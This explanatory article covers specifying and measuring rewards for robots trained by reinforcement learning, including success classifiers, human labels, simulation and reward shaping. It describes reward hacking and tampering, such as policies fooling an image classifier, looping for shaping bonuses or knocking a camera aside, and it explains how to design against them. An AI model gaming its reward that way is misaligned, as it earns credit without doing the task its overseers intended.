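# Specifying rewards and tasks for robots that learn in the real world

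## From an intended task to a reward a robot can be trained on

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, a program scores the result with a number (the reward), and a training algorithm adjusts the machine so that later attempts earn more reward. The machine learns a policy, which is a function, now usually a neural network, that maps what a robot perceives to what it does next. The algorithm doesn't refer to the task itself. If the reward goes up when a robot folds a shirt, training tends to produce a robot that folds shirts, but if stuffing the shirt behind the table raises the reward just as much, training may produce a robot that does that instead.

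Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, uses "reward specification" to mean giving a learning system its reward function, the rule that assigns a number to each state, action or whole attempt. Roy notes that many researchers in the field have never had to do this, because they report results on established benchmarks that come with a reward function. A team that wants a robot to work in a particular kitchen has no such benchmark, so it has to supply the reward function itself. The reward is one part of the team's task specification, which also includes any rules, instructions, examples or comparisons that determine what counts as doing the task.

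### The middle drawer

A person wants a robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) built this scene in a physics simulator and also ran it on a real arm. Four steps lie between what the person wants and what the robot eventually does, and each can go wrong in its own way.

The first is the wish, or intended task, which is whatever the person wants done, whether or not anyone manages to write it down. Someone who asks a robot to open a drawer probably wants to take something out of it, and would be annoyed if the robot yanked open the upper drawer as well. They may never have thought about how far the drawer needs to open. Careful engineering later on can't recover a preference that the person hasn't formed.

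The next step is to write the specification. Luo and colleagues count a rollout (one recorded execution of a policy from start to finish) as a success when the robot opens the middle drawer at least 54 mm. This specifies how far the middle drawer must open but doesn't mention the upper drawer, so a rollout that opens both still passes. They therefore separately counted every rollout, successful or not, that opened the upper drawer more than 20 mm further.

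The third step is the signal. In the simulator, a program can look up the drawer's position, but a robot with a camera has only pictures. Luo and colleagues scored rollouts with Robometer, a reward model (a neural network whose output serves as a reward) that takes eight video frames and the instruction. It scored a rollout that opened the upper drawer as high as one that opened the middle drawer, although the written rule distinguished the two.

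Finally, the robot's behaviour can fall short even when the signal matches the written rule exactly. Luo and colleagues trained some policies on the simulator's own measure of task completion, and success in simulation rose from 17.2% of rollouts to about 31%. On the real arm, policies trained this way succeeded in 20% of 120 trials. More practice may fix this kind of failure, but it won't fix a fault in the wish, the rule or the signal. It can even make such a fault worse, because a more capable policy finds the high-scoring mistakes more reliably.

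### States, observations and returns

Researchers write such a problem down as a Markov decision process, which has five parts:

- The states, s. A state is a complete description of the situation: every joint angle of the arm, the opening of every drawer, whether the gripper touches the handle.
- The actions, a, such as the motor commands the robot can send at each moment.
- The transition rule, P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of each next state s′. "Markov" means that this probability depends on the present state and action and on nothing earlier.
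- The reward, r(s, a).
- The discount, γ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

The return of a rollout is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 adds 0.35 to the return if it arrives after ten steps and 0.12 if it arrives after twenty, so a rollout that opens the drawer sooner has a higher return. With γ = 1, the return is a plain sum. A policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state, and the training algorithm searches for the policy with the highest average return.

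A real robot receives an observation, which is what its sensors report, and never the state itself. In *π*0.6*, a project of the robotics company Physical Intelligence (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), an observation consists of images from three cameras and the positions of the joints and grippers. Suppose the arm blocks the cameras' view of the drawer front. A drawer that is 30 mm open and one that is 60 mm open are different states, but they then produce the same observation, even though the 54 mm rule counts one as a failure and the other as a success. Amin and colleagues treat the observation as if it were the state, which they call a common simplification that is not true in general. It fails when the drawer is out of view, because the reward depends on how far the drawer is open and the observation doesn't show this.

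### Sparse rewards, dense rewards and proxies

A sparse reward scores only success or failure, while a dense reward scores progress at every step. Suppose three rollouts leave the middle drawer open by 0, 40 and 60 mm. A sparse rule that awards 1 for reaching 54 mm gives them 0, 0 and 1. A dense rule that adds 1/54 for each new millimetre, up to 54, gives them totals of 0, 0.74 and 1.

Under the sparse rule, the near miss scores the same as a rollout in which the arm never touched the cabinet. Almost every attempt fails early in training, so the algorithm has very little to learn from. To use the information this wastes, *SRPO* (2025) gives failed attempts partial credit for how far they progressed, judged against the policy's own successes. The success rate rose from 48.9% to 99.2% in 200 steps of reinforcement learning.

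Dense rewards have a drawback too, because someone must decide what counts as progress. Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a door-opening robot whose reward grows as it nears the handle. If the handle won't move with the gripper at its current angle, the robot has to back off and approach differently, but backing off lowers its reward. If the designer weights the distance term too heavily, the robot may be unable to discover the right movement.

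The reward used in training is a proxy reward, which stands in for the intended task. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that do not accomplish that task. A policy can do this just by maximizing the reward, without any intent to deceive. Reward tampering is a separate problem in which the policy changes the scoring process or the evidence it uses, for example by knocking the camera aside. Amin and colleagues use a reward of −1 at every step before the last, then 0 if the attempt succeeded or −C if it failed. This reward counts as sparse because the −1 is the same whatever the robot does and only the last term depends on the outcome.

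Suppose opening the drawer takes 40 steps, and the robot can also end an attempt after 5 steps by driving its arm into a safety stop. If C is 10, opening the drawer returns −40 and hitting the stop returns −15, so the best-scoring policy hits the stop. If C is 1,000, hitting the stop returns −1,005, so opening the drawer scores better. Amin and colleagues make C large so that failed attempts rank low. *EmbodyAgent* (2026), which trains a model to control a robot by writing short programs, also guards against this problem. It scores every success at least 0.8 and every failure 0 or less, and a floor in the formula keeps the policy from learning to quit early.

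### Where the reward enters in 2026

Robot training now usually starts with imitation. A common kind of policy is the vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs movements. The survey *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) describes three stages of training for such models. In pretraining, the model copies demonstrations pooled from many robots. In supervised fine-tuning, it copies tens to hundreds of demonstrations on the particular robot it will control. Neither stage needs a task reward, because the model is scored on how closely its output matches the demonstrator's. A model that exactly copies a clumsy demonstrator therefore gets a perfect score. The third stage, reinforcement learning, is the first to include task success in the objective.

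Amin and colleagues showed that that stage can work with very little reward information. Their model learned first from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, then from demonstrations of the target task. The robot then attempted the task itself, sometimes with a human operator who took over to correct mistakes, and each attempt was labeled only as a success or failure. From these labels, a second network, the value function, learned to predict how many steps remained until success. The researchers compared each stretch of an attempt with that prediction. If it went better than predicted by more than a set threshold, they tagged the action "positive", and otherwise "negative". They always tagged human corrections as positive. One label per attempt was therefore enough to tag every action in it. The policy trained on all of this data with the tag as an extra input, so operators could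 request only positive actions at run time. On making espresso and folding varied laundry, successful completions per hour more than doubled and the failure rate roughly halved.

*Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) reports a similar jump on four real-robot tasks, from an average success rate of 43.4% after imitation to 75.1% after reinforcement learning. Each of these gains covers a handful of tasks. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder argues that robotics laboratories are still mostly scaling up imitation, and that getting reinforcement learning to work for robots in general remains to be done.

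Robots are improving fast but remain unreliable. Playground, an evaluation company, reports in *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (November 2026) that general-purpose language models now hold the top two places in its robot-control index, ahead of every dedicated robot model. On the hardest tasks of one real-robot benchmark, the best of them fully finishes one in ten.

### Why games and simulators hide the problem

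Much of reinforcement learning's reputation comes from games, where the reward function can be very short. *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) recalls that the program that mastered Go received 0 at every move, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Even in Go, the programmers had to adopt a particular set of rules that lets a computer score any finished game. With those rules in place, the program could read the board and the reward was exact. Mathewson argues that people could write rewards for such environments because they had also built them, but "we do not program the world".

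Simulated robots have the same advantage. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which language models control a simulated humanoid. One task is to pour water through a coffee dripper, which counts as done when at least 150 ml has gone through and at most 5% has spilled. The simulator tracks the water, so both amounts can be looked up directly, whereas in a real kitchen someone would have to find a way to measure the spill. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes across ten tasks, and scoring them required no camera.

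Ibarz and colleagues point out that a simulator gives full access to the state, whereas on a physical robot, scoring how well a task went can itself be a hard perception problem. In most of their projects they avoided this problem, for instance by adding a motion sensor to measure the angle of a door.

Even when the state can be read directly, the reward may not capture the intended task. Mathewson also recounts how Sony AI trained a policy to race cars in the game Gran Turismo by rewarding progress around the track. When the opponent was fast enough, the policy learned to follow it and collect the reward without risking a collision. The reward was measured exactly, but the policy did not race to win until the designers added a reward for overtaking.

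### A causal model of the drawer scene

A causal model is a graph of variables, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect and a rule for how each variable depends on its direct causes. Four variables are enough for the drawer:

```
arm motion → drawer position → camera image → reward
arm motion → camera image
```

The extra arrow is there because the arm also appears in the camera image and covers part of the cabinet. In a simulator, the designer can draw an arrow directly from drawer position to reward and leave out the camera. On the real robot, the reward depends on the image, which is affected by both the drawer and the arm.

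We can use the graph by inventing some rules. The drawer position is the arm motion minus any slip of the gripper on the handle, in millimetres. The opening that appears in the image is the average of the drawer position and the arm motion, and the reward is that apparent opening divided by 100.

Suppose first that someone has only recordings of rollouts in which the gripper held. When the arm pulled 20 mm, the drawer opened 20 mm and the reward was 0.20. When it pulled 60 mm, the drawer opened 60 mm and the reward was 0.60. The reward is perfectly correlated with both the drawer position and the arm motion, and more recordings of this kind will not show which of the two it responds to. Vedder raises a related worry that nothing forces language models that learn by imitation to get causes right, because their training is "strictly observational".

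An intervention sets a variable from outside, regardless of its usual causes. For example, we can lock the middle drawer shut and let the arm pull 60 mm, so that the gripper slides off the handle. In the graph, the lock deletes the arrow from arm motion to drawer position and fixes the drawer at 0. The apparent opening is now 30 mm and the reward is 0.30. This one trial is enough to show that half of the original reward had nothing to do with the drawer.

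A counterfactual asks what would have happened in the same case had one thing been different. In one rollout, the arm pulled 80 mm, the drawer opened only 20 mm, and the reward was 0.50. To work out whether a 100 mm pull would have opened the drawer far enough, we infer from the rollout that the gripper slipped 60 mm, keep that slip, change the arm motion to 100 mm, and work forward through the graph. The drawer would have opened 40 mm, still short of the required 54 mm. In a new attempt where the gripper holds, the same pull would open the drawer 100 mm; the counterfactual gives a different answer because it keeps the slip from the original rollout. The reward for the failed 100 mm pull would have been 0.70, more than the 0.60 for the 60 mm pull that did open the drawer.

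## Measuring whether the task was done

A robot learning to open a real drawer gets no reward until someone builds a way to tell whether the drawer is open. Engineers can add instruments to the scene, ask a person to judge, or train a classifier on images. These options differ in how much work they take per task and per attempt, and in the kinds of mistakes they produce. A success detector is any program that uses sensor data to determine whether the robot completed the task.

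### Adding instruments

The most direct option is to measure the quantity in the rule. A distance sensor behind the middle drawer would give its opening in millimetres, and a short program could compare that with 54. Ibarz and colleagues describe several such arrangements. One team measured a four-legged robot's walking speed with motion capture, which tracks a moving body from outside. Another team checked grasps by reading how far the gripper's fingers had closed and comparing camera images with and without the grasp. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) mentions thermal cameras for tracking liquids and vision programs written to follow particular objects.

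The readings can be very accurate, but each new task needs its own equipment. A sensor on the middle drawer can't detect whether the robot has also opened the upper one. That requires a second sensor, and neither would help with folding laundry. The robot can also practise only where someone has installed the equipment.

A robot's own joint sensors give the position of its gripper without extra equipment. For draping a cloth over a box, Singh and colleagues tried a reward that rose as the gripper got closer to a chosen end position. The gripper moved there in a straight line, and the cloth failed to drape because that requires a curved path. The sensors measured the gripper's position correctly, but the reward didn't account for whether the cloth was draped.

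### Asking a person

A person can judge almost any task without new equipment. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained an arm to knock a chosen block out of a Jenga tower with a whip, and a person labeled each attempt when it ended. Each attempt ran for 20 steps and training took 10,000 steps, so the person gave about 500 labels in 75 minutes, or one every nine seconds.

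That is tolerable for a single short task, but a training run produces tens or hundreds of thousands of images, too many to label one by one. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to judge robot behaviour, describes a labeling tool that reduces the work. An annotator plays a video of an attempt and draws a curve between 0 and 1 showing how far the task has progressed, which labels every frame at once. A small set of these curves can then train a reward model to score a much larger collection of videos.

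Human labels stay closest to the intended task, because a person may notice that the upper drawer has moved even if nobody wrote a rule about it. But they are slow to collect and can be inconsistent. Wan and colleagues note that researchers usually treat a person's label as correct and seldom report how often the person is wrong.

### Training a classifier on images

A classifier requires a person's judgment mainly at the start, when the user supplies photographs of the task finished, such as the cabinet with its middle drawer open, and unfinished. A neural network learns to output p, the probability that an image shows success, and the reward is log p. The reward is −4.6 when p is 1%, −0.7 when p is 50%, and −0.01 when p is 99%. It often rises gradually as the robot approaches the goal, so it works partly as a dense reward.

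A robot trained by reinforcement learning tends to find states that such a classifier wrongly scores as successes. In *End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* (Singh, 2019), a plain-language account of the same research, a robot has to push a green object onto a red marker but learns instead to hold its arm in an odd pose, which the classifier gives a success probability of 1.0. No training photograph showed that pose, so the network had not learned to reject it. To prevent this, the user would have to supply examples of failure in advance from every situation the robot might reach.

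Variational inverse control with events (VICE), an earlier method by Fu and colleagues, collects the failures from the robot itself:

1. The user supplies photographs of success only. The classifier and the policy both start untrained.
2. The algorithm holds the classifier fixed and trains the policy to raise its reward.
3. It then retrains the classifier to tell the user's photographs from images that the policy produced, treating all of the policy's images as failures.
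4. It repeats the last two steps until the classifier can no longer tell the two sets apart.

Treating all of the policy's images as failures mislabels any real successes among them, but success still scores higher than the exploit. When an ordinary classifier is trained on equal numbers of images from the two sets, its best possible output for a given kind of image is u/(u + v), where u is that kind's share of the user's photographs and v is its share of the policy's images. The peculiar arm pose never appears in the user's photographs, so u is 0 and the output falls to 0. An open middle drawer appears in all of the user's photographs, so u is 1. The output is then 1/1.1, or 0.91, if the open drawer appears in 10% of the policy's images, and 0.5 if the policy always succeeds.

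VICE computes its classifier's output as D = e^f / (e^f + π(a | s)), where f is a learned score for the image and π(a | s) is the policy's probability of the action. Training the classifier adjusts f, which serves as the reward.

The classifier learns whatever separates the two sets, which could include something irrelevant. Ibarz and colleagues found that ceiling lights had switched off automatically for part of the night while their robots were collecting data. If a user takes all the success photographs by day, a classifier could score well just by rejecting dark images, and its output would depend less on the drawer.

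VICE also needed thousands of success photographs and, in its original form, millions of steps of practice. Singh and colleagues adapted it to reuse stored experience, which cut the practice time, and added active queries, which cut the number of photographs. At fixed intervals, the program picks the image with the highest success score since the last query and asks the user whether it shows success. Singh and colleagues found that querying the images the classifier is least sure about, as many active-learning methods do, worked poorly. Because the policy is trained to get high scores, the mistakes that matter most are failures with high scores, and querying the highest-scoring images tends to catch them. When VICE and queries run together, only a "yes" helps, by adding a new example of success, because VICE already treats the queried image as a failure.

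They tested the combinations on a real arm, with 80 success images per task:

| Task | Fixed classifier | Queries only | VICE only | VICE and queries | Number of queries | Practice time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% | 25 | 1.5 hours |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50 | 4 hours |
| Put a book on a shelf | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% | 75 | 3 hours |

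Each success rate comes from only ten trials, so the 60% figures are rough, but the gap between 0% and 100% is far too large to be chance. The user labeled fewer than one step in 200. The shelf had several empty slots, and the robot usually chose the nearest. The classifier could accept any empty slot, whereas a single goal image would have tied the robot to one.

### HIL-SERL

Five years later, Luo and colleagues got much better results with a fixed classifier. In their system, HIL-SERL, an operator first steers the arm through the task about ten times and clicks a button whenever the task is complete. This takes around five minutes and yields roughly 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure to train the classifier. The operator can add more images if the classifier makes obvious mistakes. The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations, and the robot starts practising with a sparse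 reward from the classifier. During practice, the operator takes over when the robot gets stuck, and the robot learns from both these corrections and its own attempts.

The table compares HIL-SERL with imitation alone on eight of the tasks.

| Task | Training time (hours) | Classifier accuracy | Who resets the scene | Imitation success | HIL-SERL success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 | 97% | Robot | 29% | 100% |
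| Install a solid-state drive | 1 | 95% | Robot | 79% | 100% |
| Clip a cable into place | 1.25 | 97% | Person | 95% | 100% |
| Assemble a car dashboard | 2 | 98% | Person | 41% | 100% |
| Hand an object between two arms | 2.5 | 99% | Person | 79% | 100% |
| Fit a timing belt | 6 | 96% | Person | 2% | 100% |
| Whip out a Jenga block | 1.25 | Person judges | Person | 8% | 100% |
| Flip an object in a pan | 1 | 97% | Robot | 46% | 100% |

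Each success rate comes from 100 trials, so a policy with a perfect score could still have a true failure rate of up to about 3%. The advantage over imitation is large even so, and on most tasks the imitation policy had the same amount of human data, including corrections. The HIL-SERL policies were also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per task against 9.6 for the imitation policies.

A fixed classifier succeeded here, though one had failed on all three of the 2019 tasks. The operator's corrections probably helped by keeping the arm near situations that the classifier had seen. When Luo and colleagues supplied 200 demonstrations but no corrections, success fell to 48% on the memory card and 0% on the dashboard, though it stayed at 100% on flipping. The operators also cropped the images to the relevant area and added examples where the classifier erred. Luo and colleagues varied the demonstrations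 and corrections but not the classifier, so their comparisons can't show how much each of these precautions helped keep the reward accurate.

*ReF-HIL* (2026) uses the system as a baseline on five new real-world tasks. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) credits this line of work with large gains in dexterity but objects that it does not explicitly address visual robustness. Luo and colleagues say they did not test generalization in unstructured environments. Each new task also needs its own classifier and training run, which is a large part of why reward models that cover many tasks are appealing.

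### When most attempts fail

A classifier that is 97% accurate can still give a misleading reward. Suppose a robot tries to open the drawer 1,000 times and succeeds in 5% of attempts. The classifier accepts all 50 successes and wrongly accepts 3% of the 950 failures, which is 28.5 on average. About 36% of the 78.5 rewarded attempts are therefore failures.

In general, if a share p of attempts succeed and the detector accepts a share t of successes and a share f of failures, the share of rewarded attempts that are failures is

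(1 − p)f / [(1 − p)f + pt].

With t = 1 and f = 0.03, this share is 75% when the robot succeeds in 1% of attempts and 3% when it succeeds in half. The reward is therefore least reliable early in training, which is another reason to start from demonstrations.

The detector's errors do more harm when they follow a pattern. If it accepts 3% of failures at random, a failure receives an average reward of 0.03 and a success receives 1, so training still favours opening the drawer, though the policy learns more slowly. But if the accepted failures are the ones in which the upper drawer opens, a robot that always opens the upper drawer gets the full reward every time, and training will make that behaviour more common. The detector will then accept more than 3% of failures, because that figure described only the robot's early attempts.

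Checking every image also makes false rewards more likely. If a detector wrongly accepts one failure image in 1,000, and the errors are independent, a failed attempt of 100 images has a 9.5% chance of receiving at least one reward. Neighbouring images look alike, so the real figure would probably be lower, but accuracy per image still overstates accuracy per attempt.

A single accuracy figure also depends on the mix of successes and failures in the images. On a set with 200 successes and 1,000 failures, a detector that rejected every image would be 83% accurate. Wan and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report wrongly accepted failures and wrongly rejected successes separately, with the number of labels each figure is based on.

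### Delayed outcomes and hidden states

Some evidence of success arrives too late to be used for training the individual steps of a task. After the HIL-SERL policies had installed the parts on a computer motherboard, the computer booted, which is good evidence that the parts were installed properly. But this test was possible only after the whole assembly, so the separate policies for the memory card, the drive and the cable learned from classifiers applied to images of each step.

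Even within one attempt, a reward at the end has to influence decisions made seconds earlier. HIL-SERL learns a function Q(s, a), which estimates the return from taking action a in state s. Each update moves this estimate toward r + γQ(s′, a′), the immediate reward plus the discounted estimate for the next step. A success first raises the estimate for the final movement, then for the one before it, and so on back to the start. On the memory-card task, γ is 0.97 and an attempt takes about 48 steps, so a final reward of 1 is discounted to about 0.23 at the beginning. A wrongly awarded reward likewise raises the estimate for every movement that led to it.

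Human help can also distort these estimates. If the operator often takes over for long stretches and finishes the task, the states before each takeover seem more promising than they would be under the robot's own control. Luo and colleagues warn that this makes the value estimates too high and training unstable.

Other outcomes may not be visible in the image. A memory card that isn't quite all the way in can look fully inserted, the arm can hide the front of a drawer, and a hand can appear to grasp an object that it isn't touching. On the memory-card task, the policy received force readings, but its classifier used only images from two wrist cameras. An engineer can add a camera or another sensor, or wait to judge until the arm has moved away. Wan and colleagues describe AutoEval, a testing system that runs a policy for a fixed time and only then classifies the final state, so it can test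 robots unattended.

### Resetting the scene

After each attempt, the scene has to be reset. A simulator does this with one command. On a real cabinet, a person can close the middle drawer and return the upper one to its starting position, or the robot can try to do it. If the reset fails and leaves the middle drawer 60 mm open, the next attempt will count as a success under the 54 mm rule even if the robot does nothing. A robot that resets its own scene therefore also needs a detector to check that the reset worked.

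AIhub's *the ingredients of real world robotic reinforcement learning* (2020) points out that earlier projects set up their environments to provide resets as well as rewards, and that ordinary environments can't reset themselves. In one such setup, described by Ibarz and colleagues, a robot learned to put a block into a shape-sorting cube while holding the cube in its other hand, which gave it the cube's position at all times and let it move the cube to a new starting position. In another, a bin's sloping sides kept objects from falling out, so the robot could practise without supervision.

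Sometimes the need to reset changes the task. Luo and colleagues counted a memory card as inserted when it was fully in its slot but had not triggered the lock, because an unlocked card was easy to remove for the next attempt.

Resets also take up much of the training time. Training on the timing-belt task took six hours. The robot moved for three of those hours (108,000 steps at ten steps per second), and the rest went to resets, pauses and computation. Each attempt was limited to 200 steps, so a person reset the belt at least 500 times.

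Repetition also wears out equipment. Ibarz and colleagues found that a grasping policy's success rate dropped by 5% after as few as 800 grasps on a single robot because the robot's fingers had degraded. Someone who saw only the lower success rate might have blamed the policy.

### The trade-off between cheap and trustworthy judgments

Wan and colleagues reviewed about 150 verifiers, their term for anything that takes a robot's behaviour and returns a score. They compare these on two properties. Availability is high when a judgment is cheap, arrives early in an attempt, and can be repeated often. Credibility is how much a high score tells us about whether the robot did the task. They sort the verifiers by who or what supplies the judgment:

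| Source of judgment | Example | Availability | Main threat to credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | Labeling each Jenga attempt | Low | People can be inconsistent |
| A written rule | Drawer open at least 54 mm | High once the state is known | The rule or the state estimate may be wrong |
| A trained model | An image classifier | High | Behaviour unlike the training data |
| The robot's own model | How confident the policy is in its action | Highest | A failure can look familiar to the policy |

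Across the four groups, the survey finds that credibility falls as availability rises, which is what it means by "no free checker". This comparison of broad groups is qualitative, since the survey doesn't measure either property on a common scale. The tradeoff explains why projects combine sources. In HIL-SERL, for example, an operator spends five minutes labeling images so that a classifier can supply thousands of judgments.

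The standard a verifier must meet also depends on its use. Someone comparing two finished policies can tolerate some random errors. But when the verifier provides the training reward, the policy is optimized for high scores, so a single kind of failure that reliably scores well can ruin the reward. Wan and colleagues report that every accuracy figure they collected came from behaviour that nobody had optimized to fool the verifier.

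Written rules follow the trend least closely. When a program can read the exact state, a rule takes almost no effort to apply and introduces no measurement error. The survey notes that, for this reason, checks on an object's exact position are mostly used in simulation.

### Rebuilding the scene in simulation

One option is to train the policy in simulation, where the state can be read directly. An engineer measures the real cabinet, builds a copy in a physics simulator, trains the policy there with a reward computed from the drawer's position, and then transfers it to the real robot. Researchers call this real-to-sim-to-real. The reward no longer needs a camera, though the policy may still use one to act.

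Vedder has "a high degree of confidence" that this approach will win. Language models, Vedder says, became much more reliable when developers began training them on the outcomes of whole attempts. Robot models trained by imitation have similar reliability problems, and Vedder thinks it is untenable for people to correct a robot by hand on every new task. A simulator can run and score attempts without a person watching. Wan and colleagues describe SimpleVLA-RL, a system that started from a single demonstration per task and reached near-perfect performance using only a simulator's success check as its reward.

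Companies are investing in the idea. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes software that turns one physical task into many reusable simulated ones, so a team can vary the scene and find failures without wearing out a robot. Docca's *Practice Makes Precise* (2026), written for the chipmaker NVIDIA, reports that researchers now use simulation for aligning gears and connecting cables as well as for walking. Both companies sell simulation technology, so they have an interest in promoting it.

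The main objection is that the reward is exact only for the simulated drawer. If the real drawer sticks and the simulated one doesn't, the policy can earn a perfect score for a pull that fails on the real cabinet. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, says that the robotics company Figure trained a robot to walk in simulation and transferred the result without changes, but that this approach works less well for many other tasks.

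Contact is especially hard to simulate. In *Sim-to-real transfer for manipulation with zero-shot embodiment augmentation via mechanical compliance*, Hughes (2026) tests a policy trained in simulation to pick up objects. When the real table was 6 mm higher than expected, a robot with a rigid gripper lifted the object in 36.7% of trials, and 53.3% of trials ended in a safety stop. With a flexible gripper and the same policy, the robot lifted the object in 63.3% of trials, and 16.7% ended in a safety stop. The simulation's success check had no fault that a better reward could fix.

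Some tasks may be easier to practise than to simulate. Luo and colleagues describe the physics of the Jenga whip as "intractably complex", because the whip bends, moves very fast and pushes against the air. Their robot learned the task on the real tower in 75 minutes, with a person labelling the outcomes.

Simulation also can't repair a rule that ignores the upper drawer, and the team still needs a way to measure success on the real robot to find out whether the policy works there. Wan and colleagues describe SureSim, a method that limits this real-world testing by pairing a small number of real trials with simulated ones and correcting the simulated success rate by the average difference. If the simulated success rate is 80% and the real trials average 15 points lower than their simulated pairs, the corrected estimate is 65%. The correction applies to the policy the team tested, so after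 further training they would need new real trials to check the correction.

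## Writing the reward as a formula, by hand or with a language model

Even when a sensor or simulator records exactly what happened, someone has to turn the measurements into a single number. Designers usually write a weighted sum, in which each term measures one aspect of the behaviour and its weight sets how much that aspect counts. For a walking robot, typical terms reward forward progress and well-timed footsteps, and penalise motor effort, jerky movement and falls.

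### A reward and its weights

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, print a short but complete example. The language model GPT-4 wrote it for a simulated hand that has to turn an object to a target orientation. At each step, the reward is

```
0.5 × rotation + 0.3 × closeness − 0.2 × spin
```

The rotation term is 1 when the object has the target orientation, 0.94 when it is 10° off, 0.60 at 30° and 0.01 at 90°. The closeness term rises toward 1 as the nearest fingertip approaches the object. The spin term applies only when the object turns faster than 0.5 radians per second.

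The weights set the trade-offs between these terms. A hand that keeps a fingertip next to the object and never turns it can receive almost 0.3 per step, which is 60% of what a perfect orientation adds. The penalty for spinning is at most 0.2 per step, so spinning increases the total reward whenever it raises the rotation term by more than 0.4. Nobody asked for these trade-offs, and few people would mention them when describing the task.

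The spin term also contains a mistake. Above the threshold of 0.5 radians per second, it equals exp(−5(w − 0.5)), where w is the speed of rotation. This is close to 1 just above the threshold, 0.08 at 1.0 and 0.007 at 1.5. The formula therefore subtracts almost 0.2 for turning slowly and almost nothing for turning fast. The code calls the term an angular velocity penalty, so someone who read only the names of the terms would miss the mistake.

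A formula with no such mistake can still contain a trade-off that its author never considered. Suppose a designer gives the robot a total reward of 1 for opening the middle drawer 54 mm, subtracts 0.002 for each joule of motor energy, and subtracts 0.5 if the arm knocks the upper drawer. The designer chose the energy weight to discourage flailing, but it also means the drawer isn't worth opening if that takes more than 500 joules. If the drawer sticks and needs 600 joules, opening it returns −0.2 and doing nothing returns 0, so the best policy leaves it shut. The penalty for knocking the upper drawer equals the penalty for using 250 joules, so the best policy will knock it whenever avoiding it would take more than 250 extra joules.

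Better weights can fix this example, though there are also tasks that no reward formula can express.

### Bonuses for progress

Reward shaping adds extra reward to guide learning toward the true goal. It helps when the true reward is sparse, but the robot can end up getting more reward by pursuing the extra reward than by reaching the goal.

In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated bicycle to ride to a destination. They rewarded it for moving closer but did not penalize it for moving away. The bicycle learned to ride in circles near the start, because it earned reward whenever the circle took it toward the destination. In 2017, Ivaylo Popov and colleagues wanted a simulated arm to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. They rewarded the height of the red brick's underside, expecting the arm to lift the brick. Instead, the arm flipped the brick upside down, which raised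 the underside without lifting the brick.

Designers can run into the same problem when they adopt a score that someone else has written. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress around it. The trained policy steered the boat in circles in a lagoon, repeatedly hitting three targets that kept reappearing. Although the boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20% higher on average than human players.

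### Potential-based shaping

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to add a bonus for progress without changing which policy is best. The designer picks a function Φ, called the potential, that gives a number to every state. For the drawer, this could be how far it is open. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount. To see why this is safe, add up the discounted bonuses over a rollout of T steps:

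```
   γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
+ γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
+ γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)
+ …
+ γᵀΦ(s_T) − γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_T₋₁)
= γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)
```

The first term on each line cancels the second term on the next, leaving γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the designer sets Φ to 0 wherever an attempt ends, the total is −Φ(s₀). If attempts never end, the total is the same as long as γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, because γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero. The robot can't affect the state it starts in, so every policy's return changes by the same amount, and the policy that was best before is still best. By the same argument, the long-run value of every action in any later state s falls by Φ(s), so the order of the actions doesn't change.

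Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. Any bonus that depends on the state, action and next state but can't be written in this form changes the best policy for some choice of environment and true reward.

The drawer shows the difference. Suppose the true reward is 1 for opening it fully, which ends the attempt, and each step either moves the drawer by half that distance or leaves it where it is. Let γ be 0.9. A naive bonus pays 0.5 each time the drawer opens by half and takes nothing back when it closes. For the potential-based bonus, Φ is 0 when the drawer is shut, 0.5 when it is half open and 0 once the attempt is over. The returns are:

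| Behaviour | True reward only | With naive bonus | With potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer in two steps | 0.90 | 1.85 | 0.90 |
| Open it halfway and hold it there | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Open it halfway, shut it, repeat forever | 0 | 2.63 | 0 |

With the naive bonus, the best policy among these never finishes. The potential-based bonus gives 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45 for opening the drawer halfway and 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 for shutting it. The −0.5 comes one step later, so it is discounted to −0.45, and the loop's total bonus is zero. Holding the drawer half open gives −0.05 per step, which gradually cancels the initial 0.45.

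The cancellation is arithmetic, so it doesn't depend on Φ being accurate. If the camera's estimate of how far the drawer is open is wrong, the terms still cancel, provided the program uses the same reading for the end of one step and the start of the next. A poor Φ can therefore slow learning without changing which policy is best.

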